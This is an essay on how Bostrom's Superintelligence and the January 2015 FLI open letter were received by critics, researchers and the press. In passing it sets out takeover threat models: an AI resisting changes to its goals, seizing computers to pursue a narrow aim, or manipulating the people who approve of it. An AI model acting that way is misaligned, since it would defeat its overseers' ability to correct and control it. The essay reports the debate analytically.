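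A January commentary on New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) was more sceptical. Bostrom had said in a radio interview that superintelligent machines should have our values, and the commentator thought this made no sense. If machines can't have values, the commentator argued, we are "just talking about making safe appliances", and if they can, they must have and understand needs of their own, so they are no longer appliances. This overlooks machines in between, such as a chess program, which ranks positions and picks its moves by the ranking but has no needs. "Safe appliances" is also a fair description of what safety researchers wanted, if the appliances can plan better than their owners. The commentator admitted to relying on memory of the interview, and several of Bostrom's critics seem to have been responding to something other than the book.

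Part of the confusion came from the books *Superintelligence* was grouped with. Strategic Studies Quarterly, a United States Air Force journal, reviewed it as popular science together with James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* and a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had used exponential trends in computing to predict human-level AI by about 2029 and an enormous expansion of intelligence in the mid-2040s. Bostrom did not rely on such trends, and he expected human-level AI later than the AI scientists in the survey that Muehlhauser reported, who gave it a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. Yet the philosopher John Searle told his readers that Bostrom expected intelligent computers "soon", and the physicist Lee Smolin believed that the whole case rested on Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. MIRI corrected both of them, and the text of the book supports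 its corrections.

### Searle's objection

Searle's essay, "What Your Computer Can't Know", came out in The New York Review of Books in the issue dated 9 October 2014. It reviewed Bostrom's book alongside *The 4th Revolution* by Luciano Floridi, another Oxford philosopher. Searle was famous for the "Chinese room", a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People pass in questions written in Chinese, he follows the rules to put together answers, and the people outside take him for a fluent speaker, although he understands nothing. Times Higher Education's *Output* sets out the argument that Searle drew from it:

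1. Computer programs consist of formal rules for handling symbols.
2. Minds have contents that mean something.
3. Formal rules are not enough to produce meaning.
4. Therefore programs are not minds.

Searle also relied on a distinction between facts that hold whatever anyone thinks and facts that depend on an observer, which he restated in his reply to an angry letter from Floridi (2014). A conscious person has information whether or not anyone is watching, but a book or a temperature gauge has it only because people read it that way. Searle thought a computer's goals also depended on an observer. We say that IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, but Deep Blue, unlike Kasparov, did not know it was playing chess or anything else. He concluded that computers literally have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He granted that a person could program robots to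 kill everyone in sight, but he thought it unrealistic that computers would set out to destroy us because of their own beliefs and desires, since in his view they have none.

Searle anticipated the objection that appropriate behaviour is enough. He agreed that it is for flying aeroplanes and winning at chess. But he argued that a malicious superintelligence should worry us only if its malice is real, and that malice can't be real without consciousness.

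His fellow philosopher Colin McGinn wrote to the magazine to praise the review. McGinn (2014) thought it exposed the confusions behind much talk about information, and presented it as a model of philosophy for the public.

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle was wrong and that the danger of AI lies in what it does, whether or not it is conscious. He pointed out that Google had gone to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe without supposing that a car might hate anyone. He also listed dangers that involve no malice, such as a system that learns to change whatever supplies its approval, including the people who approve of it.

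*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (MIRI, January 2015) replied to Searle and to a blog post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. It used Searle's own example, Deep Blue, against him. Someone trapped on a giant chessboard, where Deep Blue is moving a robotic knight that can crush them, will want to know which outcomes its moves lead to and how good it is at reaching them, and will care little whether it "really" plays chess. MIRI also cited a real case that involved no malice, in which faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost $440 million.

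A month later MIRI added two passages from the book. In one, Bostrom says he defines superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness. In the other, a note, he says he makes no assumption about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", the real beliefs and aims that Searle denied to computers. He thinks, contrary to Searle, that it could, but that the matter is irrelevant to the book. Searle mentions neither passage. He was entitled to argue that the question is relevant, but he built his case on it without telling readers that Bostrom had explicitly set it aside.

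Searle may well be right that malice requires consciousness, but his conclusion follows only if a dangerous machine has to be malicious, and Bostrom's argument doesn't assume that. The philosopher David Chalmers had dealt with the same objection before the book appeared. Forumite (2022), in *Searle vs Bostrom*, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone had answered Searle, and a reply quoted Chalmers's solution, which is to measure intelligence by behaviour alone. A system that produces apparently superintelligent behaviour will transform the world, whether or not it is conscious. Even Floridi, who agreed with Searle that digital systems can't think, held that the pressing problem was what our surroundings were enabling such systems to do.

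MIRI did admit that we don't understand consciousness well enough to rule out that a machine would need it to plan as well as people do. If a machine would need it, and programs can never be conscious, then no program could become a superintelligence. But Searle's review makes a different argument, and this one would be hard to reconcile with his concession that unconscious computers can fly planes and win at chess.

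A dangerous machine does need something that works like a desire. It has to choose actions by their expected effect on some outcome, and keep doing so when circumstances change. Deep Blue did this within a game whose rules people had supplied. MIRI offered Deep Blue only as an analogy, and agreed that a machine acting in the open world would have to work very differently. Nobody in 2014 could show that such a machine was possible, and the Chinese room argument is irrelevant to whether it is.

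### "The Myth of AI"

The other major critique was Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), published on Edge.org, a site for conversations among scientists and writers. Lanier was reacting more to news reports about Musk and Hawking than to Bostrom. He was a computer scientist who had been chief scientist of a face-recognition company that Google bought, and he said he loved such work. But he objected to the belief that programs are turning into persons who will overtake us. He called this belief a religion, with an end of days and a supreme being, and thought it harmful whether its followers welcomed the machines or feared them.

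Lanier gave several examples of the harm. Overpromising leads to AI winters, which wreck careers. People trust recommendations because they think something intelligent made them, even though nobody can tell how much such a system measures tastes and how much it manipulates them. His best example is automatic translation. The programs need new examples every day from millions of human translators, who are not paid for them and whose earnings are falling. Presenting the program as an independent mind hides these people. Lanier compared this to priests telling labourers that their pyramid is for the god.

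Lanier asked only late in the talk whether AI would destroy humanity. He imagined that someone had found a cheap way to print tiny assassination drones, and that either teenagers or terrorists sent them out, or an AI did. He thought it made no difference which, because the harm comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. He argued that society should therefore work on controlling dangerous devices, and that worrying about the algorithm was a way of avoiding that uncomfortable political problem. He added that no existing algorithm was good enough to run the drones.

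MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) replies in a footnote that Lanier's argument is like claiming that humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not their intelligence. The reply finds the weak point in Lanier's thought experiment, which stipulates that the teenagers and the AI do exactly the same thing, so it makes no difference which is responsible. Bostrom worries about a machine that would do things no group of teenagers could, such as finding devices that nobody had thought to guard. Lanier's point still holds for the weaker systems of 2014, and for any harm that people can already do without AI.

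MIRI didn't respond to Lanier's complaints about translators and recommendations. It had little reason to, since Bostrom's argument would stand even if those complaints were entirely correct. The two sides also didn't disagree much about dates. *Is AI a Myth* (2014), a Utopia or Dystopia blog post about that autumn's sceptics, reports that Lanier told *Vanity Fair* humanlike machines were likely by around 2100.

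The eighteen people in the discussion included geneticists, physicists and entrepreneurs. Brooks and Russell were among the few who had worked on AI, so critics who questioned Hawking's credentials could have questioned those of much of this panel too. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that people who fear AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that the human taste for domination comes from natural selection, which machines haven't gone through.

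MIRI welcomed Pinker's point that intelligence and goals are separate, because it amounts to accepting the orthogonality thesis, one of Bostrom's premises. But Pinker's comment doesn't address the other premise, instrumental convergence. A machine that only calculates pi has no goal of dominating anyone, but it would still get more digits if it controlled all the computers.

The writer Kevin Kelly did address an intermediate step, writing that he couldn't see what advantage an AI would gain by making its own program unalterable. Bostrom answers in the book that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has those goals later. A machine built to calculate pi will calculate fewer digits if it lets people turn it into a weather forecaster, so by its present goal, letting them is a bad plan. Kelly also wrote that, as far as he could tell, AIs had not yet made a decision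 their creators regretted. MIRI again responded by pointing to Knight Capital.

Russell described the problem in terms of optimisation, in a contribution that MIRI quoted at length. When a system sets *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a factory controller might be programmed to maximise output, with nothing in its objective about the river next door. If dumping a little more waste raises output even slightly, the optimal solution is to dump as much as is physically possible. This is why leaving something out of the objective can be worse than giving it a small weight, though the mathematics doesn't predict how powerful such systems will become.

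MIRI overstated its case when it wrote that taking over the world is a really good idea for almost any goal a superhuman AI could have. That is plausible for a machine that maximises something without limit, but much less obvious for one with a modest goal that it can finish. MIRI acknowledged the objection in a parenthesis and referred readers to Bostrom's eighth chapter, so readers without the book had to take the most disputed step on trust.

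Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI who took part in the Edge discussion, agreed with Bostrom that the perils were as real as the benefits. Pinker didn't change his mind. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2019) calls the threat "completely hypothetical", and he and Russell were still discussing it in a podcast that the Future of Life Institute (2020) published in June 2020.

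Members of the public also asked whether Bostrom was projecting human traits onto machines. In Bostrom's (2014) *Science AMA Series* session on Reddit, a reader asked him to imagine a bear writing a book about superbears. The bear would give them bigger claws and never think of a human being, so the reader asked why anyone should trust our guesses about superintelligence. This is a better objection than Pinker's. Bostrom's method partly answers it, because he tries to predict only what would be useful for almost any goal. And if we can't picture a superintelligence, we can't be confident that it would leave us alone.

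### The profile and later critics

In November 2015 *The New Yorker* published Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom, which took its subject seriously despite its alarming title, "The Doomsday Invention". Khatchadourian thought that *Superintelligence* was not meant to be deeply original, and that Bostrom's achievement was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy set of ideas from the margins of academic life. This view gives more credit to Bostrom than to the people who had those ideas first, but it helps explain why reviewers who might have ignored an essay by Yudkowsky would read a book from Oxford University Press.

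Later academic critics repeatedly brought up the films. Wilks argued that science fiction had motivated the revival of the idea in Bostrom's book. But he also traced it to Good and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that machines might come to think more intelligently than we do. Both were mathematicians, and in any case an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar made a more substantial criticism in his 2016 paper "Don't Worry about Superintelligence". He accepted that nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence friendly, but distinguished unsolved problems that we can reasonably expect to solve from those we can't. He put this one in the first group and concluded that a very improbable disaster shouldn't delay the benefits of AI. But that expectation may be reasonable only if enough people worry about the problem to do the work Bostrom was asking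 for.

Agar returned to the subject in 2025 with a colleague, Vilaça. Their paper, *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argues that people have a limited supply of worry, and that Skynet is so gripping that it draws worry away from climate change. MIRI had already treated the two causes as competitors in its reply to the Edge discussion, arguing that much less top talent should be going into climate change and much more into AI safety, because thousands of people were already working on the climate and only a handful on AI.

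On the whole, serious reviewers did not treat Bostrom as a crank. Some thought him too speculative, and Searle thought him confused about what a computer is. Lanier's comparison with religion came closest to ridicule, but he aimed it at a whole technical culture and said he liked many of its members. In January 2015, MIRI wrote that it was surprised by how positive and thoughtful most of the coverage had been, "some overused clichés aside". It complained that most people would come away knowing only that Stephen Hawking found AI scary. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015) describes how nearly 200 public intellectuals answered Edge's annual question that same month, which was about machines that think. The wording of the question credited the term "Superintelligence" to Bostrom.

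## The open letter of January 2015 and its headlines

Critics could object that Hawking, Musk and Bostrom lacked relevant credentials, because none of them built AI systems. That objection applied much less to the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in January 2015, since dozens of AI researchers had signed it, including several of the most famous in the field. The letter was also much milder than anything Hawking or Musk had said, but within a day some news sites were presenting it as an effort to save humanity from machines.

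### A conference without reporters

The letter came out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, held from Friday 2 to Monday 5 January. The journalist Erik Sofge reported in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had planned the conference for at least six months, so planning must have begun within about six weeks of FLI's launch at MIT. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Tallinn paid for the event, which had 79 participants.

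The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept reporters out of its conference in Puerto Rico. In *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission, to "facilitate candid and constructive discussions". They called this "Chatham House Rules", although the usual rule lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. Sofge found that FLI hadn't told journalists about the meeting beforehand and wouldn't give out a full list of participants afterwards. By October FLI had put the programme online, with many speakers' slides and a group photograph naming the people in it.

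The photograph shows Ilya Sutskever of Google, all three founders of DeepMind, and Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society. It also shows safety researchers, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Sandberg, along with economists, law professors, Google's general counsel and Musk. Hawking is not in the picture, though most headlines about the letter named him.

Only one of the four main sessions was about superintelligence. The others covered the effects of AI on the economy, how and when people might build human-level AI, and law and ethics. The session on superintelligence was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and its speakers were Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell.

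FLI said the press rule was meant to encourage candour and didn't mention ridicule. Still, an AI professor on a panel with that title would have had reason to be cautious if reporters had been in the room. The rule predated the headlines about the letter, so they can't have prompted it, though the coverage of 2014 may have.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute published the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on Sunday 11 January. It is about a page long and begins with recent progress in speech recognition, image classification, translation and driverless vehicles, and with the prospect of more investment now that even small improvements are worth large sums. The signatories call the potential benefits huge and think AI might help to end disease and poverty. They then say it is important to study how to get those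 benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

The letter's one recommendation is more research on making increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". The signatories explain the phrase by adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The words "risk", "danger", "robot" and "superintelligence" don't appear in the letter.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) attached a longer document to the letter, with examples of useful research from economics and law to computer security and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification). The letter does not mention superintelligence, so reporters would have found it only in the attached document, in one section among many. A grant summary in FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes the document as calling for research on systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

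More than 70 people had signed the letter when it came out, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). *Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (Shanks, 2015) reported over 5,000 signatures by 22 January, more than 50 of them from Google. By the end of the year there were over 8,600, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known researchers in deep learning. The magazine of Dietterich's society reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and listed the earliest signatories in order, with Russell first, Musk 37th and Hawking 46th.

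### The headlines

Musk described the letter accurately when he announced it on Twitter the day it came out. Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015) quotes his tweet, in which he said that leading AI developers had signed a letter "calling for AI safety research". Yet the article reports that Musk and Hawking issued the letter themselves.

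The technology news site CNET published its story the next day. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, opened by saying that a "sociopathic supercomputer" able to enslave mankind was still decades away. He described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond human control, although the signatories had recommended research and made no pledge. Further down, he quoted the letter correctly. The picture showed an ape-like walking robot. According to its caption, preserved in a copy of the story on a private blog, End of the Age's *And just how do you stop every government or scientist* (2015), the robot might be useful on the moon, "or it could be a stepping stone toward humanity's destruction".

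*Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015), from the Irish technology site Silicon Republic, reads more like a tabloid story. It carried a picture of a Terminator and turned the letter into a promise that AI won't end humanity. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, his answer to Edge's annual question, Tegmark (2015) says some reports were even more lurid and quotes two phrases from the press without naming the outlets.

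Other reports were more careful. Griffin's (2015) *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research*, in the *Independent*, had a fair headline above a picture of Hawking and the out-of-control computers of *I, Robot*. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) had a sober headline and a photograph of a real humanoid robot from the University of Zurich.

| Source | Date in January 2015 | Wording | Compared with the letter |
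|---|---|---|---|
| The letter | 11 | "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" | |
| Statt, for CNET | 12 | "Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines" | The letter mentions no threat to mankind |
| BBC News, as Popular Science sums it up | 11–15 | A call to rein in AI research | The signatories wanted more research |
| Silicon Republic | 12 | "Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity" | There was no deal |
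| Outlets quoted by Tegmark | Within a day of the letter | "apocalyptic"; "warning of a robot uprising" | The letter doesn't mention robots |
| Griffin, for the *Independent* | 12 | "call for research to avoid dangers of artificial intelligence" | Close, with "dangers" in place of "pitfalls" |
| *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* | 12 | The title is the headline | Accurate |

In the table, the CNET and Silicon Republic headlines exaggerate the letter by adding a danger to humanity that it doesn't mention. The BBC's headline, if Sofge summarized it fairly, reverses the letter's request.

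Several reports misled readers by mixing the letter with older quotations, without exaggerating anything in it. ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* quoted the letter at length and accurately, but also repeated Hawking's December warning about the end of the human race and Musk's October remark about the biggest existential threat. A hurried reader could easily have thought that these quotations also came from the letter. On the science site IFLScience, the text fairly described a call for caution, but the picture caption said that leading thinkers wanted to act now to "prevent the creation of terminators".

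Not every outlet took this approach. CIO headlined its trade report *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, a description most of the signatories would probably have accepted.

### Sofge against the press

On 15 January, Sofge announced his article in a Slashdot post, *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI* (malachiorion, 2015), which claimed that technology reporters were getting the story wrong "on purpose". In the article, he wrote that many journalists weren't just missing the point about AI: "They are lying to you."

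Sofge argued that lazy reporting had produced the headlines. Neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped write the letter. They had taken text from the website and added old remarks by Musk and Hawking, who were speaking outside their specialities. Sofge thought reporters did this partly for speed and partly on purpose, because the more they find out about an AI apocalypse, the weaker the story becomes.

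FLI's secrecy may have made this worse. Reporters had heard none of the talks, so they worked from a mild letter, a technical document and whatever they could find in the archive. They could have called FLI, though, as Sofge did.

He spoke to Selman, who had contributed to both the letter and the research document, and to Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard who had co-founded FLI. Selman said the letter was meant to calm the fears the press was stirring up and to draw attention to more immediate problems, such as a mortgage company's software that breaks the law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. Selman called AI taking over "one angle that you could worry about", but said it was not a big worry for him and his colleagues.

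Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence. She said FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people" trying to build beneficial machines. Sofge thought the coverage made the letter look like an act of contrition and punished FLI for mentioning superintelligence at all.

Then Musk announced that he was giving FLI $10 million for safety research. In a video he talked about outcomes from which human civilisation might not recover. Sofge updated his article the same day, admitting that he had either underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence immediately or underestimated how panicked Musk was. He had interviewed two people and read the documents, as he thought reporters should, but still misjudged what FLI was going to do. The headlines he had attacked were wrong about the letter but closer to Musk's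 fears.

### Two ways to read the letter

Tegmark was just as annoyed with the press as Sofge was. He wrote on Edge that fear sells advertising, and that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI without "a picture of a gun-toting robot". Most of the pictures with the January reports showed robots or machines from films, but only Silicon Republic's Terminator fits his description at all well.

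But this complaint is only the first of eight in his text, and most of the others concern people who dismiss the danger. He answers those who say that superhuman machines are impossible, that they won't arrive in our lifetime, that they couldn't control us or that they have no goals. When people point out that AI isn't malevolent, he replies that we don't generally hate ants, but if we want to build a dam where there is an anthill, that is too bad for the ants. (FLI later published a page of AI myths in the same spirit.) He saw journalists who exaggerated the danger as one of several obstacles to taking superintelligence seriously.

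Selman took it much less seriously. He told Sofge that studying superintelligence was a job for "a few people", who might first try to define the problem. He also gave a technical reason to doubt that a machine could keep improving itself until it far surpassed us. Many problems get exponentially harder as they grow. If every added variable doubles the number of possibilities a program must check, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Enormous increases in computing power might therefore add very little ability.

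This is a good reason to doubt a sudden explosion of intelligence, but a weaker reason to doubt superintelligence in general. A machine can surpass people without solving such problems exactly, since people can't solve them exactly either. Selman wouldn't rule superintelligence out.

Selman and Tegmark were both on the committee that planned the conference, and the letter's wording covered both men's concerns. A system that fails to "do what we want" could be Selman's mortgage software or the machine that floods Tegmark's anthill. The signatories did not have to agree on how bad such a failure could be, which is probably why so many could sign. But as a result, nobody could tell from the text alone how worried they were.

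Sofge wrote that only a tiny minority of AI researchers were extremely concerned about superintelligence. Tegmark reported that most of the AI researchers at the conference put the odds of human-level machines in our lifetime above 50%. Both may be right, because researchers can expect such machines without fearing them, and because FLI had invited people interested in the question.

### Musk's gift and the grants

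Musk gave the letter as his reason for the gift. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers had called AI safety important and that he agreed with them. Critics who objected to his lack of credentials thought he should defer to researchers, and here he was claiming to do so. The headlines left this out. Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015) was one of the livelier ones. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* was more sensational, though the article also quoted FLI's explanation of the programme.

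FLI announced the grants on 1 July 2015. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, won a total of about $7 million. The applicants had asked for $105 million, so FLI funded about 7% of the amount requested.

FLI's figures agree on the number of grants but not on the total. Its annual report puts the total at $7.1 million, and its current page on the programme gives $6.5 million. The amounts listed one by one in the annual report add up to $6.7 million:

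| Type of grant | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4,756,023 |
| Policy research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 |
| All grants | 37 | $6,704,830 |

The Future of Life Institute had set aside $6 million of Elon Musk's gift for this round of grants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had recently made AI risk a priority, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It also supplied a reviewer, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

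The grants covered both readings of the letter. The largest went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge policy centre led by Bostrom. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. MIRI received two grants, which together with the centre's made up a little over a quarter of the money. Russell got $342,727, the most for any single project, to study how machines could learn human values. Selman received $24,950 for work on computational complexity, the subject behind his doubts about an intelligence explosion. Most of the other projects were conventional computer science or policy research, and only two of the 37 titles contain the word "superintelligence".

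### What the publicity cost and what it brought

The coverage clearly upset some researchers, including Krakovna and Selman. One of the grants was for a summit on AI and jobs that, according to its summary, would offer an informed discussion in place of the "typically-alarmist and over-the-top accounts" in the mainstream media. Open Philanthropy considered FLI's lack of a public relations professional a minor risk, though it was pleased with how the publicity around the grants had gone. It also saw some danger that growing attention would lead to bad regulation, but expected its grant to reduce that danger on balance.

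It is harder to show that the headlines did lasting damage. Thousands of people signed the letter after CNET and the BBC ran their stories, though some may have signed because of them, and a count of signatures doesn't show who stayed away. FLI's page announcing the letter, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), listed the CNET and BBC reports as "sample media coverage", alongside the article in which Sofge attacked them.

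The benefits are easier to count, but most came from the letter and the closed conference and had little to do with the press. Musk spoke at the conference and announced his gift four days after the letter came out. The best evidence on what followed is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). By then the grant programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and the grantees had organized or taken part in 87 workshops. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell got language similar to FLI's into one of the agency's calls for proposals.

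Open Philanthropy had helped to fund the programme it was judging, and FLI's staff reviewed the update before publication, but it was fairly frank about the weaknesses. Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers were relabelling work they would have done anyway as AI safety. About eight of the grants went to people in the effective altruism movement, who would probably have pursued similar projects without the money. Open Philanthropy thought that articles about AI risk had recently become somewhat more accurate and more sympathetic, but didn't know how much the grants had contributed.

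By July 2015 FLI was handling the press differently, issuing a press release while Tegmark gave interviews. *Terminator Genisys* was opening that week, so the release brought up the film before reporters could. Tegmark said that the Terminator scenario was dangerous only because it drew attention away from the real problems of future AI. Fortune (2015) reported that Musk and the others weren't imagining the usual Hollywood disasters with terminators. Malay Mail (2015) quoted Tegmark on the race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. Both articles conveyed FLI's point, though two articles are too few to prove that the new approach worked.

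FLI stayed publicly active after the headlines. It backed two more open letters that year, one on autonomous weapons and one on the digital economy, and claimed more than 1,000 news articles about its work. It spent about 3% of its $2.9 million on outreach, mostly on its own news site, and planned to do more in 2016.

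## AI researchers who dismissed the warnings

Some researchers signed FLI's mild letter but still dismissed the warnings from Musk and Hawking. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015), a blog post, lists Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, among the signatories. Both men told journalists that fears of a machine takeover were far-fetched. The best-remembered dismissal came from Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google.

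### Overpopulation on Mars

The website Fusion interviewed Ng in February 2015, and the interview is now on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. Ng said he didn't work on the problem of evil AI for much the same reason that he wasn't "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might one day settle Mars, overpopulate it and pollute it, he said, and the problem would then be urgent, but nobody could usefully work on it today.

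Ng saw no path from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that turns evil. Self-driving cars and speech recognition were becoming more intelligent, he said, but most people he talked to didn't think they were on the way to sentience or consciousness. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, and cited machine translation as evidence. The systems of the time had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it, so he concluded that people must learn in some other way. He said evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know when, or how to work productively on something so distant. He worried more that machines would take people's jobs, much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers.

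The interviewer had asked about the next forty years, and noted that Ng didn't actually answer.

Ng's "evil" and "sentience" belong to the version of the warning that Muehlhauser had disowned two months earlier, so that part of the argument misses Bostrom. The part about time is more serious. A small calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives within 30 years, spread evenly over the period, and that the safety research takes 20 years. (Muehlhauser, in his article for the World Economic Forum, expected it to take several decades.)

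| Safety research begins | Research is ready | Chance that superintelligence comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 20 | 6.7% |
| In 5 years | Year 25 | 8.3% |
| In 10 years | Year 30 | 10% |

Waiting ten years raises the chance of being caught unprepared by 3.3 percentage points. That is a large risk to accept if the whole population is at stake, even though superintelligence probably won't arrive in the period. To support his conclusion, Ng would have to be nearly certain that superintelligence is a long way off, and he said he didn't know.

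But the calculation assumes that research done now is useful, and Ng denied this. If nobody can tell what an advanced machine will look like, the first ten years of work may address the wrong kind of machine. The research would then be ready in year 30 whether it began now or ten years later. This is the best argument for Ng's view. The papers that came out of FLI's grants are some evidence against it, though a published paper isn't necessarily useful.

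The comparison with Mars also implies that there would be plenty of warning. A planet would fill up slowly and in plain view, and people could stop sending ships. One of the main disagreements between the two sides was whether AI would give decades of notice.

Ng repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, a day after Google's AlphaGo program beat a top professional Go player. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he accepted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about. He didn't object to other people forming a committee to study the matter, "but I don't want to be on it". He did take job losses seriously, expecting AI to replace jobs within a couple of years and suggesting a basic income or paying people to study. American unemployment kept falling over those two years, so his forecast seems to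 have been early.

Some people who worried about AI thought the interview was bad publicity. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a thread on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), the person who posted the link didn't think Ng had added anything to the debate, but feared his remark would push the subject back towards being a "weird problem only weird people will spend time worrying about", just as Musk and Bill Gates were getting people to listen. Another participant pointed out that Ng had rejected the Hollywood version and the idea that the danger was close, but hadn't said whether an intelligent machine could have harmful goals.

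### Centuries, decades and fog

In November 2014, before Ng, Rodney Brooks, a founder of the robot makers iRobot and Rethink Robotics, said that the danger was too distant to matter and told worried readers to "chill". His essay, reprinted by Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), calls worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering" and an immense waste of time. A writer at the technology site Motherboard approvingly called the essay an "internet suplex", after the wrestling throw.

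Brooks thought that outsiders had mistaken progress in one part of intelligence for progress in all of it. Deep learning could pick out pictures of cats, but the program could not tell that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander. He argued that computing power alone would not close the gap. People had built winged aircraft for over a century, but engineers had only recently got one to land on a branch as birds do, and they did it by working out the mathematics of stalling, with faster computers only helping. Brooks thought that, with spectacular luck, an AI with the intentions of a lizard might appear in the next thirty years. A malevolent AI would need to understand the world, handle objects better than people can and outwit them. He considered each of these much harder than landing on a branch, and expected the work to take thousands of scientists and engineers, "most likely, centuries".

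Brooks then cited evidence that weakens this forecast. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, and found that experts did no better than other people and that forecasters tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that nobody knows and that everyone is guessing. If so, "centuries" is also a guess. It may have been a better guess than "twenty years", given how often the short forecasts had failed, but if nobody knows, it is hard to justify telling people to relax.

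LeCun was more cautious about dates. He gave his view in February 2014, before Hawking and Musk made headlines, in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014). He was sure that people would eventually build machines to rival human intelligence, but doubted the "singularity", a runaway acceleration in technology, because progress that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens. He said researchers with a new method feel they are driving on a highway when they are really in a foggy parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He listed five earlier methods that had gone through hype and backlash, and thought deep learning, his own speciality, might be next.

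AI's history of hype and collapse explains much of the researchers' irritation. LeCun wrote in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades and that somebody had to stop it. An article in *Prospect* also cites fear of hype as a reason for the field's reluctance to discuss superintelligence.

Etzioni's objection was also mostly about timing. In December 2014 he published an article arguing that AI would empower us, not exterminate us. A reader in the LessWrong thread *Etzioni* summarized it as the claim that general AI won't happen, at least not soon. Another reader recalled that Etzioni had co-written a 1994 paper on long-term AI safety. In it, he and Daniel Weld asked how to make software agents obey something like Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being. Etzioni later told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of fifty or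 a hundred years and more, which puts him closer to Bostrom than the headlines suggested.

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, was blunter. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, quotes him as calling a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy us "purely science fiction". Like Selman, he based part of his case on problems that become exponentially harder as they grow.

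### Machines without wills

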